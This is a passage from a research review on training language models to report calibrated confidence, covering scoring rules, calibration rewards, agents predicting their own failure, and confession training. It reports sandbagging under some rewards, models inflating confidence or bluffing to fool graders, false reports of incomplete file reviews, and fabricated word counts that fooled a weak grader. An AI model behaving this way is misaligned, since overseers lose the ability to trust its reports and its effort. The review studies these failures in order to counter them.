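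The incentive arises because a forecaster loses less when the outcome is easier to predict, so it can improve its score by pushing the outcome toward certainty in either direction. If the agent's chance were $0.18+0.4c$, the honest report would be 30%, but a report of 0% would score best. For two outcomes, the bound that Oesterheld and colleagues derive for the Brier score limits the error to half the strength of the influence, which is 20 points in these examples.

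They prove that other rules can make the error as small as desired when there are two outcomes and the influence has a known limit. But these rules must make accuracy matter vastly more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on them might learn little about the rest of the scale. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

Changing the procedure is more promising. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest holding the outcome probabilities fixed while adjusting the forecast, then repeating this with the new probabilities. Under suitable conditions, this leads to an honest forecast, because the forecaster never gets credit for influencing the result. Another approach is to score forecasts that nobody has acted on. For self-assessment, the developer could record an agent's estimate, hide it from everyone until the work is finished, and train only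 on those cases. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) adds audits to a model of this problem and constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation.

A developer could also ask for conditional forecasts, such as the chance of success with one hour of computing and with three, and score only the forecast for the option the manager chose. The agent could still use its forecasts to influence that choice. Oesterheld and colleagues cite a proposal by Yiling Chen and colleagues (2014) to remove the incentive to do so by having the manager sometimes choose at random.

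This problem probably matters less in ordinary training on fixed questions, where a program checks the answer whatever the model's estimate. It could matter more if developers trained agents on records of real work, where users had chosen what to check based on the agents' estimates.

### Taking confidence out of the quality grade

A proper rule cannot fully offset a grader's bias toward confidence, so the best solution is to remove the bias. The simplest way is to delete the stated confidence before the grader sees the answer, then score it separately against the outcome. The grader's reward no longer depends on the number, so $s$ is zero and the honest report earns the highest expected reward under Brier-1. One of Leng and colleagues' remedies also hid the stated confidence from the grader, but its linear reward favored extreme numbers, which a Brier penalty would avoid.

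If a grader prefers answers that begin "This is certainly correct", the model can still earn reward by sounding sure, even when its numerical confidence estimate is deleted before grading. It may then state a high number to match its tone. A developer could have another model rewrite each answer in neutral language before grading, and ask for the estimate in a separate message after the grader has finished.

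If the grader has to see the confidence, the developer could measure the slope by attaching different confidence levels to the same answers, then subtract it from the reward. Any error in the measurement remains as bias. If the true slope is 0.2 and the developer subtracts 0.15, the model should still overstate its confidence by 2.5 points when $\lambda=1$. A slope that varies between kinds of answers would be harder to cancel.

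Developers can also train the estimate separately from the answer. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, let a model finish its answer and check whether it is right. They then take the probability $q_i$ that the model gives to writing each whole percentage $i$ from 0 to 100 as its confidence, and train it to reduce

$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(y-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

This is the model's average Brier score over the numbers it might write. It is lowest when the model puts all the probability on the number nearest the true chance of success, such as 67 for a chance of two-thirds. Because the answer is already fixed, the training gives the model no reason to fail on purpose. The formula also doesn't depend on a grader's opinion.

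Wu and colleagues take the estimate from the critic, the second network that PPO trains to predict the reward. When the reward is correctness, the critic's training loss is a Brier score. The critic doesn't write the answer and isn't rewarded for a high estimate, but its prediction isn't the model's own statement about its work.

None of these measures helps if the grader's verdict is wrong, because a proper scoring rule rewards predicting whatever outcome the developer records. Suppose a model's work is right 40% of the time, and the grader approves all the right work and half of the wrong work. The grader will approve 70% of the work, so the highest-scoring estimate is 70%, which accurately predicts approval but overestimates success by 30 points. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that grading mistakes may distort confidence in this way. A developer could avoid this by scoring estimates only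 on a random sample of thoroughly checked work, which would make 40% the best estimate to report again.

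## Do calibration rewards work when models are trained on them?

Models become much less overconfident when training rewards accurate confidence, but they usually remain poorly calibrated on new kinds of question. Damani and colleagues tested RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which uses the Brier-1 reward. Brier-1 gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the Brier penalty. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B with RLCR and another on correctness alone (RLVR). In a third of the questions they removed one of the two paragraphs needed to answer, and in another third they removed both, so the model often had good reason to be unsure.

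| Questions | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind | None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Same kind | RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Same kind | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other sets | None | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Six other sets | RLVR | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other sets | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR lowered accuracy on the training task by less than one point. The higher AUROC means that the model had learned to give its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones, not just to lower every estimate. On the six other datasets, RLCR cut the calibration error by more than half compared with RLVR. But the model was right 56% of the time on these datasets, and if the remaining error is mostly overconfidence, it still stated about 77% confidence on average.

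Damani and colleagues also trained a separate copy of the model to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right. Its ECE was 0.07 on the training task and 0.24 elsewhere, slightly worse than the RLCR model's ECE when judging its own answers.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained three models on mathematics with both rewards, then tested them on mathematics and on factual and scientific questions:

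| Model | ECE, mathematics: RLVR / RLCR | ECE, other subjects: RLVR / RLCR | Accuracy lost on mathematics with RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.40 / 0.22 | 0.50 / 0.20 | 2.0 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.32 / 0.16 | 0.48 / 0.22 | 0.6 points |
| Llama 8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.35 / 0.29 | 0.53 / 0.28 | 7.4 points |

The benefit carried over to new subjects in every model, though an error of 0.20 or more remained. The loss in accuracy varied widely. Lee and Lee reduced both problems by having the model rate its reasoning as well as its answer, and penalizing it for giving high ratings to the reasoning behind wrong answers. For Qwen3 8B, this lowered the ECE on other subjects from 0.22 to 0.17.

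### When failing on purpose pays

Brier-1 gives a model no reason to fail on purpose. Tan and colleagues also trained models on Brier-2, which makes giving up pay below a 50% chance of success, and on Log-1, where the threshold is about 65%. These are the accuracies of Qwen2.5 3B on questions from which the researchers had removed some of the source texts:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
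| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier-1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Brier-2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Log-1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The Brier-2 model gave about a sixth fewer correct answers than the model trained on correctness alone on easy questions, and less than half as many on hard ones, as expected if it was giving up where it was least likely to succeed. Log-1, which makes giving up the better-rewarded choice more often, caused a larger drop.

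The incentive did not always have this effect. On a set of mathematics problems called BigMath, Brier-2 caused almost no loss of accuracy, even on problems the model solved only a third of the time. Perhaps the model solved so many of the other problems that it never learned to give up. On a harder set, DeepMath, both rewards drove accuracy almost to zero.

The Brier-log hybrid gives a model no incentive to answer incorrectly, but on DeepMath it still reduced accuracy on easy problems from 53% to 33%. The drop probably came from the training process rather than the incentive.

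On BigMath, calibration clearly depended on how harshly the reward punished overconfidence. Brier-1 and the hybrid reward produced good calibration, but a reward that punished overconfidence very lightly left the model almost as overconfident as one rewarded only for correctness.

### Training the answer and the estimate separately

RLCR gives one reward to the whole response. If a model solves a problem correctly but states 30% confidence, it earns 0.51 instead of 1, so the correct solution is reinforced less. Ma and colleagues avoid this with decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), in which the model writes its solution first and its confidence afterwards. The reward for correctness affects only the text of the solution, and the reward for calibration affects only the confidence number. The calibration reward therefore can't teach the model to fail on purpose to get a better calibration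 score.

They also changed the target for the confidence number. A single answer is either right or wrong, which gives a noisy signal about a problem that the model solves 60% of the time. Ma and colleagues combine the result of each answer with the average result of the whole group of attempts at the same problem. The average is especially important here because, as Tan and colleagues point out, DCPO's reward is not a proper scoring rule. It penalizes the absolute difference between the stated confidence $c$ and the target. Against single outcomes, the average penalty at a 60% success rate would be

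$$0.6(1-c)+0.4c=0.6-0.2c$$

which is lowest at 100% confidence. Against a group average of 60%, the penalty is lowest at 60%.

On five sets of competition and textbook mathematics, DCPO reduced the ECE of Qwen3-8B from 0.435 before training to 0.128. The trained model was as accurate as one trained on correctness alone, and its accuracy was 4.3% higher than with RLCR. These results support separating the two rewards, but they can't show how much of the improvement came from the separation and how much from the group average.

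### Why a correct incentive can fail

Reinforcement learning can reinforce only the responses a model produces. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of success and writes "95%" in 98% of its responses and "40%" in the other 2%. Nearly three-quarters of groups of 16 responses will contain no "40%", so updates from those groups will have no calibrated response to reinforce.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* derives the size of this effect. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model writes confidence value $i$, let $u_i$ be the average reward for writing it, and let $J$ be the average reward over all values. The push on value $i$ is

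$$\pi_i\,(u_i-J)$$

In the example, stating 40% earns 0.30 more reward than stating 95%, but the push toward 40% is only about 0.006. If the model wrote both numbers equally often, the push would be 0.076, or 13 times as strong.

Reasoning models rarely state low confidence before they are trained with calibration rewards. Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR lowered its ECE but did not improve its AUROC. The model mostly stated a few confidence values, and training changed how often it used each one until its average confidence was about right. Its success rate was 39.1% lower on one set of mathematics problems than on another, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

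The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning begins. The researchers sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that answer's own result, which counts as 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the target is 80% for the right answers and 30% for the wrong ones. The model then learns by imitation from equal numbers of examples for each target, learning the confidence number from every example but the reasoning only from correct ones. Starting reinforcement learning from this model improved calibration and discrimination for all five calibration methods they tried, while accuracy stayed similar.

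The same difficulty can make a model give up altogether. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, trained a small network to navigate mazes. Reaching the goal earned 1, retreating to an easily reached safe square earned 0.4, and hitting a wall or running out of time earned nothing. Every maze had a solution, so a good enough network would have earned the most by always reaching the goal. But within a few updates, two standard algorithms produced a network that always retreated, which left no successes to reinforce. When retreating earned only 0.1, the network hardly ever retreated.

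Arora and colleagues replaced the average reward with

$$(1-c)\log p_S+c\log(1-p_E)$$

where $p_S$ is the probability of success, $p_E$ the probability of error, and $c$ the value of the safe option. The first term falls without limit as success becomes rare, so the push toward success does not disappear. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, their most cautious setting reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% while costing 3.1 points of success.

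The logarithms also change the model's best strategy. If its chance of success is 10% and $c$ is 0.8, always abstaining gives the highest average reward, but the new objective is highest when the model attempts the problem about 22% of the time.

### When people see the scoring rule

People can misreport their beliefs under a proper scoring rule too, but for a different reason. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, studied a rule that, like Thaler's, pays in chances of winning a prize. Telling participants about the incentives made their reports less truthful. An earlier version, *Belief Elicitation* (2020), reports that when the incentives were transparent, error rates were above 40% and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. Participants were most truthful when the experimenters withheld the numbers behind the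 payments.

The false reports leaned toward the middle of the scale, apparently because people misperceived the incentives. Daniel Banko-Ferran, Valeria Burdea and Jonathan Woon later found, in *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, that such incentives did not always produce better data than simple unpaid questions.

Reinforcement learning doesn't require a model to understand the scoring rule, because the updates favor whatever earned more reward. So these results are weak evidence about training, but they are a warning for anyone who explains a scoring rule in a prompt. If a model then lowers its estimate from 95% to 80%, it may be reporting more honestly, or it may be drifting toward the middle as people do. Asking about tasks it almost always completes would help distinguish the two, since an honest estimate for those tasks should stay high.

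### Training agents to predict failure

An agent has to estimate its chance of success while it is still working, often long before the outcome is known. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B state, after every action, its chance of eventually completing the task. The tasks were simulated housework (ALFWorld), text adventures (TextWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). After each attempt, a Brier-based reward scored each estimate against the outcome.

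The first experiments used recordings of the untrained agent:

| Environment | AUROC before training | AUROC after training | AUROC from step number and length of output alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| TextWorld | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| WebShop | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

An agent that is still working after many steps is often failing, so the step number alone helps predict success. In two of the environments, step number and output length predicted success better than the trained agent did. When Hathidara statistically controlled for both, the trained agent's AUROC was still between 0.63 and 0.81, while the untrained agent's was close to chance. Training had therefore taught the agent more than to lose confidence over time.

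Hathidara then trained the live agent in ALFWorld. Its ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and its success did not drop. Depending on the exact reward, the AUROC for the first three steps rose by 0.05 to 0.10, compared with 0.02 for an agent rewarded only for writing its confidence in the right format. Hathidara ran each version once, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

Most of the gain came from recognizing which tasks the agent would fail. The agent was much worse at telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same task. Its estimates could help a user decide which tasks to give to somebody else, but would help less with deciding when to interrupt an attempt.

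The choice of scoring rule made little difference to discrimination. On WebShop, six rewards gave AUROC values between 0.82 and 0.88, even though some were not proper scoring rules. But AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so an improper rule could still have made the estimates too high or too low.

### When the grader can be fooled

All these experiments used tasks whose outcomes a program could check. When nobody can check the work reliably, a model gets the most reward by predicting the grader's verdict. In the earlier example, the model is right 40% of the time but wins approval 70% of the time, because the grader accepts half of its wrong work. Scored against the grader's verdicts, stating 70% gives an average Brier penalty of 0.21, while stating the true 40% gives 0.30. A calibration chart based on those verdicts would show the inflated estimate as perfectly calibrated.

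Better self-knowledge would not solve this. A model that knew which of its answers were wrong would earn the most reward by stating 50% confidence in each of them, because the grader will pass half. If it also knew which mistakes the grader would miss, it would earn the most by stating 100% for those, so it would express the most confidence in its most deceptive work. Training may also make the answers more persuasive. If the grader came to accept three-quarters of the wrong work, the estimate that earns the most reward would rise to 85%, with no change in the model's true success rate.

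Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied a simpler case in which the reward pays for a claim that nobody checks. Their models examined computer programs, half of which contained a bug. Answering "correct" always earned an amount $b$. Answering "buggy" earned $r$, but only if the model supplied an input on which the program really failed. If the model's attempts to find such an input succeed with probability $p$, reporting a bug earns more on average when

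$$\frac{p\,r}{b}>1$$

One model started with $p=0.735$. With $r=1$ and $b=0.8$, the ratio is 0.92, so calling a buggy program correct earns more reward than being honest. The researchers tested this condition on programs, logic puzzles and school mathematics, where the unchecked answer was "I don't know". Runs with a ratio below 1 usually ended with the model almost always bluffing, unless its ability to find valid evidence improved early enough for honesty to earn more reward. No run with a ratio above 1 ended that way.

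Rewarding bug reports much more heavily caused a different error. At a ratio of 3, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy. A developer who can't check claims of success therefore can't solve the problem just by raising the reward for reporting faults.

On one set of logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov also examined the activations of models that had become dishonest. A probe fitted before training could still read the right answer from the activations afterwards. This is better explained by a change in what the models reported than by a change in what they believed. But the models were judging puzzles that researchers had given them, so the result may not hold for models' beliefs about their own work.

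### Rewarding admissions of failure

A developer can reward a model for admitting failure without a reliable grader by giving it tasks known to be impossible, because any claim of success must be false. OpenAI reported reducing o3's false claims this way. Yet when Smyth and colleagues had the later GPT-5.6 models review files, 93.6% of the models' reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. Of all the reports on incomplete reviews, 48.4% claimed the review was complete, and another 45.2% did not mention that it was incomplete.

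This does not show that the training failed. Nobody tested copies of the GPT-5.6 models trained without it, and those might have been even worse. Smyth and colleagues did not test o3 on the same reviews, so there is no earlier figure to compare with, and the models differ from o3 in many ways besides this training. The tasks also differ. A model might learn to admit that a missing file makes a job impossible without learning to admit that it skipped files it could have read.

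Chance differences between training runs are another obstacle. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B to report its failures on an arithmetic puzzle, then trained it further with a reward for solving the puzzle. The reward did not depend on whether the model admitted failure. They repeated this further training 20 times with different random seeds. The models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Ten admitted failure more often than before the further training, and ten less often. Changing only how the computer grouped its calculations, which altered rounding errors, moved the share of failures admitted from 19% to 85%.

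One model's admission rate is therefore weak evidence about any particular change to its training. A fair test would train several copies with impossible tasks and several without, then give them all the same reviews. Feng and colleagues also found that the rate of a neutral phrase varied widely across runs when training included no rule for using it, but was almost perfectly consistent when training included an explicit rule. Rewarding admissions directly might also make them more consistent, not just more frequent.

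OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a confession after its answer, listing what the instructions required and whether it complied. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep the reward for cheating and get more by admitting it.

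Across tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. If that is a share of all cases, the share of violations it failed to confess must be higher. This figure can't be compared with the 93.6% for GPT-5.6, because the model here was asked directly to report any shortcomings, while the file reviewers wrote ordinary reports.

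The confession grader can also be fooled, but Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* why the model may still do better by being honest. Suppose it has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the task grader with a false solution, so cheating has the higher expected reward. A lie in the confession might also succeed half the time, but it is easy for the model to show how it cheated and for the confession grader to check. If an honest confession convinces that grader more than half the time, it has a higher expected reward than the lie.

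An OpenAI experiment supported this. A weak model graded both the answers and the confessions on writing tasks with strict word counts. The trained model learned to fool the grader by writing false word counts after its sentences. Its answers became less accurate, but its confessions became more honest and eventually disclosed nearly all its violations.

The argument assumes that the model knows what it did wrong. OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from genuine confusion, for example because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake. Confessions can therefore expose a strategically misleading report, and perhaps a habit of hiding gaps, but they can't correct an estimate that is too high because the model overlooked a bug.
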